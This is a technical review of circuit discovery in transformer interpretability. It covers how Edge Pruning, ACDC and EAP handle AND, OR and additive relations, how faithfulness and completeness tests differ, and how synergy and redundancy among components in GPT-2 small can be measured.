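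Learned masks choose edges by optimisation. Edge Pruning, from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), gives every edge an adjustable number z between 0 and 1, and the next component receives the blend z · clean + (1 − z) · corrupted. Training leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts all the z values together to keep the output close to the full model's with as few edges as possible. A threshold on z then determines which edges are kept.

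In the toy OR gate, the output is 1 whenever z₁ + z₂ is at least 1. One edge is enough, so optimizing for fewer edges removes the other, and the starting values of the masks determine which one remains. The AND gate reaches its full output only when z₁ = z₂ = 1, so both edges stay.

| Search | AND, noising | OR, noising | AND, denoising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (ACDC) | All inputs | One input | One input | All inputs |
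| Linear estimate (EAP) | All inputs | None | None | All inputs |
| Learned mask (Edge Pruning) | All inputs | One input | One input | All inputs |

All three recover every additive input in both directions. Conmy and colleagues had already built the OR version of the toy model and reported that ACDC and an earlier learned-mask method each kept one of the two heads, while a ranking by slopes kept neither. Chen and colleagues added the AND and additive versions and the denoising direction.

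More recent searches have the same gap if they only use noising. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that learned masks find much smaller circuits than ranking by slopes does. However, rewarding small circuits favors dropping every spare OR input. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) runs EAP first and trains masks only on the edges that pass, with a cut-off meant to keep weakly scored but cooperative components such as the S-inhibition heads. An OR input with a score of zero would fall below any such cut-off and be excluded before the masks are trained.

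### The labelling rule

Chen and colleagues search the same model twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and compare the two circuits:

- An edge found only by noising gets the label AND.
- An edge found only by denoising gets the label OR.
- An edge found by both gets the label additive.

They tested these labels by removing one or two edges in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, choosing the edges at random 30 times for each receiver. The results fit the definitions.

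By the arithmetic above, the labels determine the result of removing both senders if the network has only two and changes in the score add up from step to step, as they do for the logit difference. This doesn't hold in GPT-2 small, because denoising restores an edge while the rest of the model is corrupted, whereas the removal test keeps the rest of the model clean. The agreement is therefore evidence that the labels hold in both settings, at least on average.

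The OR result is the weakest of the three, because removing a single irrelevant edge would also do little damage. However, the denoising search found these edges because restoring them had an effect, which suggests that they are relevant.

### One edge of each gate gets the wrong label

The rule assumes that noising finds no OR edges and denoising finds no AND edges. By Chen and colleagues' own account, greedy search finds one. An example with four senders shows what follows. Suppose a receiver adds the result of an AND gate to the result of an OR gate:

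B = (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄)

With everything intact, B is 2. A greedy search that tries the senders in numerical order gives this result:

| Sender | True relation | In the noising circuit | In the denoising circuit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | AND | Yes | No | AND |
| A₂ | AND | Yes | Yes | Additive |
| A₃ | OR | No | Yes | OR |
| A₄ | OR | Yes | Yes | Additive |

The search wrongly labels one edge of each two-input gate as additive. In a gate with n inputs, it labels n − 1 edges correctly and one wrongly. Learned masks have the same problem because they also keep one edge of each gate in the direction that should find none. Which edge each of their two runs keeps may depend on the starting values, but the number of errors is the same.

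Removing one and then two edges would not necessarily expose the mistake. In this network, removing A₂ causes a damage of 1, and removing A₄ causes none because A₃ is still there, so removing one of the two at random causes an average damage of ½. Removing both causes a damage of 1, and additive edges of equal size would show the same doubling. Only the differences between single removals, some causing a damage of 1 and others 0, would reveal the error.

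The error also limits which gates the test can sample. If a greedy search labels only one edge of a two-input AND gate correctly, the test cannot remove two correctly labelled AND edges from that gate together. Pairs of AND edges must then come from gates with at least three inputs, or from different gates at the same receiver. For an OR gate with three inputs, removing both correctly labelled edges should do no damage, because the mislabelled edge can still keep the gate working on its own.

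EAP avoids this error. It finds no OR edges by noising and no AND edges by denoising, as the rule requires, so it labels the edges in the toy network correctly even though it recovers fewer of them than the other searches. Activation patching that resets each edge before testing the next would also work, but it needs one run per edge for noising and another for denoising.

Neither repair handles nested gates. In (A₁ AND A₂) OR A₃, corrupting any single sender has no effect, and restoring a single sender has an effect only if that sender is A₃. The rule therefore labels A₃ as OR and misses A₁ and A₂. Chen and colleagues restrict their analysis to receivers connected directly to the output, and acknowledge that further gates between a receiver and the output make it difficult to isolate each gate's effects.

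### How large the two circuits should be

The labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising circuit has many more edges than the denoising circuit, it contains additive edges that the denoising search left out, and the rule labels them AND. If the denoising circuit is much larger, the rule labels its extra additive edges OR. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits about the same number of edges.

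They support this choice with a misalignment score. The AND version removes an edge i from the set C of edges labelled AND, then a second edge j into the same receiver, and measures how far the output moves between the two steps. In a real AND gate it should not move. They subtract the same quantity for a smaller set C*, obtained by deleting some of the edges in C:

score = E[D(C∖i ‖ C∖{i, j})] − E[D(C*∖i* ‖ C*∖{i*, j*})]

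Here E is an average over pairs of edges and D is the distance between two outputs. A high score is meant to indicate that some edges labelled AND are additive. The purpose of the subtraction is not obvious, since a random part of C should contain about the same proportion of mislabelled edges as the whole. The OR version compares how single and double removals change the output. It adds a constant of 1.5 to keep the score positive, so the size of the score has no natural meaning.

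In a test on indirect object identification, Chen and colleagues kept the noising circuit at 100 edges and increased the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. The AND score was high when the denoising circuit was much smaller than the noising circuit, and the OR score rose when it was much larger. They consider both scores acceptable when the denoising circuit has about 100 edges. They tested only one task and one size of noising circuit, and they did not test a model whose gates they knew in advance.

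The rule labels an edge AND if it is only in the noising circuit, and OR if it is only in the denoising circuit. If the two circuits have the same number of edges, the rule must therefore produce as many AND labels as OR labels, whatever the model.

Suppose the model uses 60 AND edges, 10 OR edges and 30 additive ones. A perfect one-at-a-time search would find 90 edges by noising and 40 by denoising. Extending the denoising circuit to 90 would add 50 edges whose restoration has no effect, and any of these outside the noising circuit would be labeled OR. Cutting the noising circuit to 40 would drop 50 real edges, and any additive edges among them would also be labeled OR.

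Heimersheim and Nanda note that noising is typically more sensitive than denoising, so using the same threshold for both searches, instead of the same size, may not make them equally strict. They recommend a narrow set of prompts to reduce the difference.

### What the gates connect in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues took gates from ACDC and looked up their components in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described for indirect object identification. AND gates almost always joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needs both duplicate-token and previous-token heads, and a name mover needs both S-inhibition and induction heads. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, or several S-inhibition heads feeding one backup name mover.

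We would expect this if OR relations come from interchangeable parts and AND relations from steps that depend on each other. The previous-token example also matches how Wang and colleagues explain induction heads. The duplicate-token heads fit less well, because in that account they work alongside the induction heads and pass their signal directly to the S-inhibition heads. The pattern comes from examples in the graphs of one task, and those graphs show most gates incompletely because greedy search puts one edge of every gate among the additive edges.

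Additive gates often involved MLP blocks and combined early layers with late ones. They spanned the most layers, and OR gates spanned the fewest. The three name movers had an additive relation at the output, even though ablating all three hardly affects the model's performance. This is because corrupting only the edge from a name mover to the output leaves the input of every later head unchanged, so the backup heads' outputs don't change either. Ablating the whole head changes those inputs, so the backup heads can compensate. The relation between edges can therefore be additive even when the relation between the same components is closer to OR.

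### Contribution and proportion

Chen and colleagues compared the importance of the three gate types by replacing whole gates and measuring the change in KL divergence. They also divided each gate's effect equally among its edges, so an AND gate with two edges and an effect of 0.8 counts as 0.4 per edge. Additive gates contributed most by a clear margin, while AND and OR gates contributed about equally. Chen and colleagues conclude that additive gates form the main framework of a circuit.

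The labelling rule makes this result more likely in two ways. First, it labels an edge additive if the effects of removing and restoring it both pass the cut-off, which happens more easily for strong edges than for weak ones. With a cut-off of 0.1, an edge with a removal effect of 1 and a restoration effect of 0.2 counts as additive, even though it behaves more like AND. Second, an additive gate can have a single sender. If all of a component's input comes through one edge, as with the neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, that edge is both necessary and sufficient, so it is labelled additive even though there is no other input to add it to.

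The proportions of AND, OR and additive edges vary with the search method. Chen and colleagues counted each type in circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, which they found by combining the effects of noising and denoising in one search. This combination makes the circuits more complete and more alike between runs. ACDC gave nearly equal numbers of the three types, EAP gave far fewer OR edges, and Edge Pruning gave few OR or AND edges.

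They attribute the differences to how each method selects edges. ACDC keeps any edge whose effect is above its threshold, even if that effect is small. EAP and Edge Pruning favour edges that have a large effect of their own, and keeping a two-input AND gate uses two edges for the effect of one gate.

The labeling errors could also explain ACDC's equal thirds. If a circuit had equally many AND and OR gates, each with three inputs, and no additive relations, greedy search would label two edges of every AND gate as AND, two edges of every OR gate as OR, and the remaining edge of each gate as additive. Each label would then cover a third of the edges. Nothing suggests that GPT-2 small is built this way, but the observed proportions can't rule it out, so they are weak evidence of how common the three relations are in the model.

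Later work on editing, including *CLUE* and *Navigating by Old Maps*, nevertheless uses the rule unchanged. In *CLUE*, wrongly labeling an edge as additive constrains the edit more than necessary. If an OR edge in the capability to keep is mislabeled this way, the method requires keeping it, even though another input could replace it. If an AND edge in the capability to remove is mislabeled, the method requires removing it, even though removing its partner would be enough. If these errors require the same component to be both kept and removed, the two capabilities seem to conflict, when correct labels would have shown a way to separate them.

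## Why a circuit can reproduce a behaviour and still be incomplete

A search that keeps one edge of an OR gate and discards the others still returns a circuit that gives the same answers as the full model when run on its own. But if an engineer removes that circuit from the model, the edges the search discarded remain and still produce the behaviour. Researchers therefore test separately whether a circuit reproduces a behaviour and whether it contains everything that supports that behaviour.

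### Faithfulness and two tests of completeness

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. Let G be the full model's graph and C the circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside C and measure D(G ‖ C), the distance between the two outputs, often as a KL divergence. A smaller distance means a more faithful circuit.

Completeness has two definitions. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the idea, remove the same part K from both the circuit C and the full model G and check whether the outputs still match. The circuit is complete if the difference between the outputs, D(C∖K ‖ G∖K), stays small for every K inside C. Later studies remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how much the output changes. They consider the circuit complete if this change, D(G∖C ‖ G), is large.

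The knockout test is stricter than the removal test. If K is empty, it compares C with G, which is the test of faithfulness. If K is the whole of C, it compares a fully ablated model with a model that lacks only the circuit, and these match only if nothing outside the circuit can support the behaviour. The test also covers every subset in between, and a circuit of 100 edges has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, about 10³⁰. Researchers can therefore try only a sample, which may miss the subset that would show that the circuit is incomplete. For this reason, Chen and colleagues use the removal test.

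In reliability engineering terms, a faithful circuit is a path set, and a circuit that passes the removal test is a cut set.

### The smallest circuits that pass each test

Chen and colleagues derive the smallest edge set for each test, assuming that every gate feeds directly into the output. An AND gate fails if any one of its n inputs is missing, so a faithful circuit must include all n, while the removal test requires only one. For an OR gate, a faithful circuit needs only one input, and the removal test requires all n. Both tests require every additive edge.

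| Relation among n inputs | Edges needed for faithfulness | Edges needed for the removal test |
|---|---|---|
| AND | n | 1 |
| OR | 1 | n |
| Additive | n | n |

The network B = (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄) outputs 2 when intact. The circuit {A₁, A₂, A₃} also outputs 2, so it is faithful, but removing it only lowers B to 1 because A₄ remains. Removing the circuit {A₁, A₃, A₄} lowers B to 0 because only A₂ remains, but this circuit outputs only 1 on its own.

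The faithfulness test also does not single out one circuit. A model with ten two-input OR gates has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small faithful circuits. Only one set of edges passes both tests, the one that contains every edge of every gate.

This uniqueness disappears when gates are nested. In (A₁ AND A₂) OR A₃, the circuit {A₁, A₃} passes both tests even though it omits A₂. It is faithful because it contains A₃, and removing the circuit from the full network leaves only A₂, which is not enough to produce an output of 1. The knockout test reveals the omission. When A₃ is removed from both the circuit and the full network, the circuit outputs 0, while the full network still outputs 1 because it has A₁ and A₂.

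### Tests in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues compared noising circuits with circuits from a combined search on three tasks in GPT-2 small: indirect object identification, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and completing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves" rather than "herself". They used ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning to find circuits of six sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges.

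The combined search adds the effects of noising and denoising. ACDC discards an edge only if the sum of its two effects is below the threshold, and EAP adds its two estimates of each edge's effect. Edge Pruning trains one mask for noising and another for denoising, then averages them, because the two goals can conflict when training a single mask.

Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, as measured by both KL divergence and accuracy. As the derivation predicts, the gap was widest for EAP, which finds no OR edges by noising.

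They also generated 30 circuits from different random seeds and measured the Hamming distance between pairs, which is the number of edges found in only one of the two circuits. The table shows how much the average distance fell on the indirect object identification task when the search included denoising.

| Edges in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
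| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The distance fell in every setting on all three tasks, as we would expect if spare OR edges cause the variation. The size of the effect is harder to judge because Chen and colleagues report only the differences, not the distances. A fall of 3.4 edges could be most of the variation or a small part of it. The fall is larger for larger circuits, which they attribute to those circuits containing more OR gates, but it is roughly proportional to circuit size. As circuits grow, it goes from 3.4% to 2.5% of the edges for ACDC, and from 8% to 10% for Edge Pruning.

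The results for two of the methods also have simpler explanations. Averaging two masks could reduce random variation in Edge Pruning even if both masks came from noising. EAP makes no random choices of its own, so its circuits should differ little between seeds.

Combined circuits were about as faithful as noising circuits, except with EAP, where they were clearly more faithful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity makes it hard to show that their circuits are superior, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. But one edge of each OR gate is already enough for full faithfulness, so finding the other edges cannot raise the faithfulness score.

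### Causes that counterfactual tests miss

Philosophers encountered the same difficulty long before interpretability researchers did. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces it to the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this theory, event E depends on event C if E would happen with C but not without it. Ablation applies the same test to a component.

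The test fails under overdetermination, when several causes are each sufficient for an effect. In a standard example of this OR relation, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would shatter it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so neither rock counts as a cause under the test.

In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Backup heads are the equivalent in a language model. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the active cause and miss only the backup, but it misses both if the backup takes over completely. Preemption is still easier to investigate than overdetermination, because a researcher who has found one cause can ablate it and see what takes over, whereas with overdetermination they don't know where to start.

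Causal dependence isn't transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker wouldn't have ducked without the boulder and wouldn't have survived without ducking, but would have survived without the boulder, so the survival doesn't depend on it. Similarly, one component can strongly affect a second, and the second can strongly affect the output, while the first has little effect on the output because it also triggers something that cancels the change.

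Transitivity holds if the middle component is a bottleneck, meaning that every route from the earlier component to the later one passes through it, and the earlier component can set it to any of its possible values. Mueller suggests that the whole residual stream at a given layer could serve as a bottleneck. Single heads and neurons rarely do, because information can go around them.

A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output can leave out the steps that build an intermediate result. Mueller gives an example from an earlier study, which found a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small open model. The circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but showed no inputs to it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target, instead of the model's answer, and found a chain of features that detect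 individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. The search also found features of doubtful relevance, such as one for numbered citations.

Mueller suggests that editing may only require knowing the components that directly affect the output. Overdetermination is the more serious problem for editing, because an OR input that the search missed can preserve the capability after the edit. He proposes ablating components when they are active and activating them when they are not, which extends noising and denoising beyond matched pairs of inputs.

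In 2024, Mueller conceded that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that joint causes are often additive, so each has a measurable effect of its own. Chen and colleagues later reported OR edges in GPT-2 small, which are evidence of overdetermination, but whether an edge counts as OR depends on the labelling rule, and the model is small.

### Every circuit in a small network

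Finding several circuits for one behaviour doesn't prove that the model contains OR relations, since an unstable search could also produce them.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) tests every possible circuit in a small MLP trained to compute XOR. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR with perfect accuracy. Several circuits can therefore fit one task even without arbitrary choices in a search algorithm. The count is high partly because it includes non-minimal circuits, and adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit has few chances to fail.

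Méloux and colleagues then listed every consistent way to interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates and found 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average. The interpretations vary because a neuron's activation is a number, and someone has to decide which values count as true. As with McCulloch and Pitts's idealised neurons, the choice of threshold can turn an OR into an AND.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

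In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 that overlap as little as possible. Their search trains a mask over the edges, as Edge Pruning does, but sets the ablated edges to zero. It rewards circuits that get the answer right, have few edges and damage the model when removed. Each new search also penalises edges reused from earlier circuits.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports two circuits for indirect object identification, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each with 100% accuracy. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of their union. On other benchmark tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11%. The paper describes these overlaps as close to chance. In a graph of about 32,500 edges, two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap on indirect object identification is roughly twice chance.

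Removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing between two names, so the two circuits cannot simply be two inputs of an OR gate. If each were a separate sufficient route, removing one would leave most of the other in place and the model would still succeed. In a monotone system, a circuit that passes the removal test must share at least one edge with every faithful circuit. Either some of the 96 shared edges are essential, or the edges outside the circuits interfere when one circuit is removed.

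Across 20 searches, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* takes this as evidence against a common mechanism. But the paper also reports that a shared core of 11 edges still solved the task more than 90% of the time with everything else set to zero. The circuits therefore share a part that matters for the task, though it is a tiny fraction of each one.

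Within this core, three edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a single path from the input through the first MLP block to one attention head in layer 10, and from there to the output. Removing them from the full model gave the following results:

| Removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Any one of the three edges | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

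The numbers resemble those expected from a majority gate, which works with any two of its three inputs. This is surprising for edges in series, because cutting one already breaks the path, so cutting a second should add little. Accuracy well below 50% also means the damaged model picks the wrong name more often than random guessing would.

The head on this path is one of the two negative name movers, which suppress the names they attend to. The three-edge circuit keeps only the head's content input, so its attention weights can't depend on the text. If it attends equally to every position, it will suppress "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once. That would produce the right answer without any of the steps that Wang and colleagues found in the intact model. A circuit that solves a task in isolation may therefore use a shortcut that the full model doesn't rely on.

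Without the three edges, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. When the researchers split the prompts by the order of the names, the search found accurate circuits without these edges, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that no component is indispensable. But the split makes the task easier, because if the names always come in the same order, the right answer is always in the same position, and a circuit can succeed without identifying which name is repeated.

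The training objective also affects how much circuits differ. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 34% when Edge Pruning had to match the full model's distribution over all tokens, but 6.4% when it only had to predict the right name. The paper's explanation is that matching the whole distribution forces the search to keep edges unrelated to the task. Another possibility is that rewarding only the right answer lets the search build solutions that the full model doesn't use.

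### Sums that agree by chance

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* explains, without invoking OR gates, why different circuits can each be enough for the same task. Suppose five edges add 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the logit difference, and the task needs a total of 6. Then {5, 1}, {4, 2} and {3, 2, 1} are each enough, even though every edge has its own additive effect and none is a backup for another.

The paper's theorem extends this to large networks with a counting argument. It assumes that each edge adds a fixed amount to each logit on each test prompt, whatever the other edges do. A circuit's effect is then a list of D sums, one for each combination of prompt and logit. If a circuit has s edges and no edge adds more than B in either direction, each sum lies between −sB and sB. Dividing this range into steps of width δ gives at most

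(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

boxes. If there are more circuits than boxes, two circuits must fall into the same box, and their sums then differ by at most δ everywhere. If the right answer leads by a large enough margin, such a small difference cannot change it. A stronger version of the counting condition guarantees that the two circuits have few edges in common.

The guarantee is limited because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of prompts. In the theorem, each head and MLP block has one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. If we compare circuits only by their logit difference, divided into 1,024 steps, 16 prompts give 2¹⁶⁰ boxes. That is more than the number of circuits, so the guarantee no longer applies. The finer graph in the experiments has about 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ circuits of 1,000 edges, which extends the guarantee to about 640 prompts.

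The counting argument also shows only that two circuits agree with each other. Their agreement with the full model is one of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem therefore makes chance agreement plausible, but it doesn't show that the circuits in the experiments agreed by chance.

### Different inputs and different levels of detail

Circuits can also differ because the search used different text. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task the same and varied how common the words were. The model had to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer was "D". They obtained 75 circuits by running ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh samples of words from each of four frequency bands and from a mixture.

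Circuits from two samples of the same band were hardly more alike than circuits from different bands, although the circuits looked specialised, with larger ones for rare words in all but the smallest model. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% within bands and 36.6% between them. Edges that appeared for only one band improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest.

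Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC was selecting among interchangeable edges, and that small differences in the text influenced which ones it selected. To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

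Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero, so these circuits aren't separate alternatives either. A model would behave this way if the task needed several steps (an AND relation) and some of those steps had interchangeable routes (an OR relation). The circuits would then share the essential steps and differ in which routes they included.

How much circuits seem to differ also depends on whether researchers evaluate edges or whole components. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains at least one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* likewise reports that its circuits share far more components than edges. This helps engineers who edit whole components, because removing a component cuts all its outgoing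 edges. Redundant edges protect a capability from such an edit only if they come from different components.

### Components that every task needs

A circuit can also pass the removal test because it contains parts that the model needs for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP blocks and were found with the integrated-gradients version of EAP, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second attribution method, the gap was 5.4 points.

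With the first method, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average. Circuits for the same task from the two methods overlapped by only 23%, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but they varied from one example to the next. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit. Neither level of detail gives a fixed set of parts that belongs to one task alone. The removal test should therefore also measure damage to other tasks, because otherwise a general breakdown would count as evidence of completeness.

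### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results when researchers remove the parts in which two circuits differ. Take two faithful circuits for the same task, and let U₁ be the edges found only in one and U₂ the edges found only in the other. Removing each set from the full model, and then both together, should give:

| Why the circuits differ | Loss from removing U₁ or U₂ alone | Loss from removing both |
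|---|---|---|
| U₁ and U₂ have an OR relation | Little | Large |
| Their contributions are additive | Some from each | About the sum of the two |
| The search kept edges that don't matter | Little | Little |

Components that every task needs will tend to be in both circuits. Researchers can identify them by removing the part the circuits share and measuring performance on unrelated tasks.

The score should be continuous, such as the logit difference, because accuracy can make additive contributions look like an OR relation. Researchers should also repeat the test with more than one kind of ablation. In the word-frequency experiment, edges specific to one frequency band gave a small extra benefit on that band under resampling ablation, but this advantage disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues used zero ablation.

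Bayat Makou and colleagues note that their results can't distinguish a model with truly redundant routes from one in which several small subgraphs happen to fit, and that doing so would require targeted ablation of multiple circuits. The three-edge experiment in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* is a step toward such a test because it removes edges both singly and together. But the paper reports only accuracy for it, so the sudden drop after two removals could come from an OR-like relation or from two moderate losses that together push the score below the threshold.

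## Measuring synergy and redundancy among several components

The interaction of two components is the effect of intervening on both minus the sum of the effects of intervening on each. If L is the loss of score when components are removed from the intact model, then

I(A₁, A₂) = L(A₁, A₂) − L(A₁) − L(A₂)

As in the toy network, it is −1 for AND, +1 for OR and 0 for additive components.

### Larger sets and the direction of the intervention

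The Möbius transform extends the definition to sets of any size. It gives each set the part of its joint effect that its smaller subsets don't account for. For three components,

I(A₁, A₂, A₃) = L(A₁, A₂, A₃) − L(A₁, A₂) − L(A₁, A₃) − L(A₂, A₃) + L(A₁) + L(A₂) + L(A₃)

For any set T of components, the transform sums (−1)^(|T|−|S|) · L(S) over all subsets S of T, where |T| is the number of components in T. Summing the interactions of all subsets of T gives back L(T), so the transform loses no information.

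Researchers can also start with every component removed and measure the gain G from restoring some of them. With two components, restoring both gains L(A₁, A₂), while restoring A₁ alone gains L(A₁, A₂) − L(A₂). The interaction therefore changes sign:

G(A₁, A₂) − G(A₁) − G(A₂) = −I(A₁, A₂)

An AND relation now gives +1 and an OR relation −1. With three components and unit effects, the two directions give:

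| Relation | Intervention | Each component | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Removal | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| OR | Removal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | Removal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | Restoration | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | Restoration | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Additive | Restoration | 1 | 0 | 0 |

AND and OR swap values when the direction changes. The three-way interaction is +1 for both relations in both directions, so its sign can't distinguish them. Removing components in pairs also fails to reveal a three-way OR relation, because the remaining component preserves the capability.

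Interactions can also describe nested gates. For (A₁ AND A₂) OR A₃, the pairwise interactions under removal are +1 for {A₁, A₃} and {A₂, A₃}, which are the two minimal cut sets, and 0 for {A₁, A₂}. The three-way interaction is −1 because removing A₃ leaves A₁ and A₂ as an ordinary AND gate, which changes their interaction from 0 to −1.

The words "synergy" and "redundancy" usually describe the effects of restoring components. Components are synergistic if they contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions, as in an AND relation, and redundant if they contribute less, as in an OR relation. Removing redundant components together, however, does more damage than the sum of removing each one alone. A reader who doesn't check whether components were restored or removed can therefore mistake one relation for the other.

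### Unique, redundant and synergistic contributions

A single signed number hides the fact that two components can be redundant in one setting and synergistic in another. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, replace it with three numbers for each component. Their method keeps a set C of components, ablates the others under study, and measures the error E(C). The gain from restoring component i is then

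G(i | C) = E(C) − E(C ∪ {i})

They compute this gain for every possible C and use three of the values: the smallest gain, the largest gain, and the gain π when every other component is ablated.

- Unique contribution: U = smallest gain
- Redundant contribution: R = π − smallest gain
- Synergistic contribution: S = largest gain − π

The three add up to the largest gain. For head A₁ in the toy transformer, with error measured as the shortfall from the intact output, they match the three relations exactly:

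| Relation | Gain with A₂ ablated (π) | Gain with A₂ intact | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the nested gate (A₁ AND A₂) OR A₃, however, A₁ gets U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1. These values show that A₁ needs another component to have an effect, but not that A₃ can replace it, because R compares A₁'s effect in other settings only with its effect when everything else is ablated.

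Scoring pairs of components recovers the missing relation. Aghilar and colleagues calculate the interaction of two components under restoration for every possible set of other intact components. The pair's synergy is the largest positive value, and its redundancy is the absolute value of the most negative one. In the nested gate, A₁ and A₂ have a synergy of 1, while A₃ has a redundancy of 1 with each of them. The labelling rule based on single-component patching finds only A₃ here.

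### What the theorem on three-way XOR covers

Aghilar and colleagues support their approach with a theorem about a function of three random bits, x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃. Their method replaces any missing bit with a random one, which makes the expected output ½ whatever the known bits are. All single effects and pairwise interactions are therefore 0, and the three-way interaction is +½ when the correct output is 1 and −½ when it is 0.

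Some pairwise scores include only the pair's own Möbius term, so they are 0 for every pair and don't detect the relation. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, average a pair's interaction over the settings of the remaining inputs. The third bit is present for half the weight in this average, so these scores are +¼ or −¼, which looks like a relation between two inputs. The three-part split gives U = 0, R = 0 and S = ½ for each bit.

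The theorem applies to this function and, according to the accompanying remark, is not a universal impossibility result. The same problem arises whenever all the interactions involve three or more variables, but many circuits also have pairwise interactions. The theorem also does not show that a single number per set is inadequate for sets of every size, since the three-way Möbius term detects the relation. The three-part split is similarly limited because it cannot distinguish an AND relation among three components from XOR. Both give U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1, although AND is monotone and XOR is not.

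For small networks trained on three-way XOR, Aghilar and colleagues report that their scores were about 320 to 412 times as large as those of five standard pairwise methods. For the methods that should give ¼, the theorem implies a ratio of about 2. Averaging over inputs could explain the gap, because scores of +¼ and −¼ would cancel. We can therefore learn little from the large ratios about how much information a pairwise score loses on a single input.

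### Attention heads in GPT-2 small

Aghilar and colleagues also applied the method to ten heads from the indirect object identification circuit. They tested all 1,024 subsets with mean ablation, used the logit difference as the score, and repeated the experiment with five samples of prompts. An extension covered a 26-head version of the circuit.

The clearest synergy was between induction and S-inhibition heads, with an average synergy of 0.383 and redundancy of 0.003. This fits an AND relation in series, since the S-inhibition heads pass on the signal from the induction heads. The clearest redundancy was between a duplicate-token head and an induction head, at 0.226 with no synergy. Both signal that a name has occurred before, so we expect that one could replace the other.

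The table compares the results with the gate labels from paired noising and denoising. Each cell gives synergy first, then redundancy.

| Types of head | 10 heads | 26 heads | Label from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 / 0.003 | 0.475 / 0.045 | AND, at name movers |
| Duplicate-token and previous-token | 0.024 / 0.067 | 0.040 / 0.074 | AND, at induction heads |
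| S-inhibition with each other | 0.200 / 0.039 | 0.148 / 0.158 | OR, at backup name movers |
| Name movers with each other | 0.272 / 0.165 | 0.203 / 0.236 | Additive, at the output |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 / 0.226 | 0.198 / 0.244 | Additive, at name movers |

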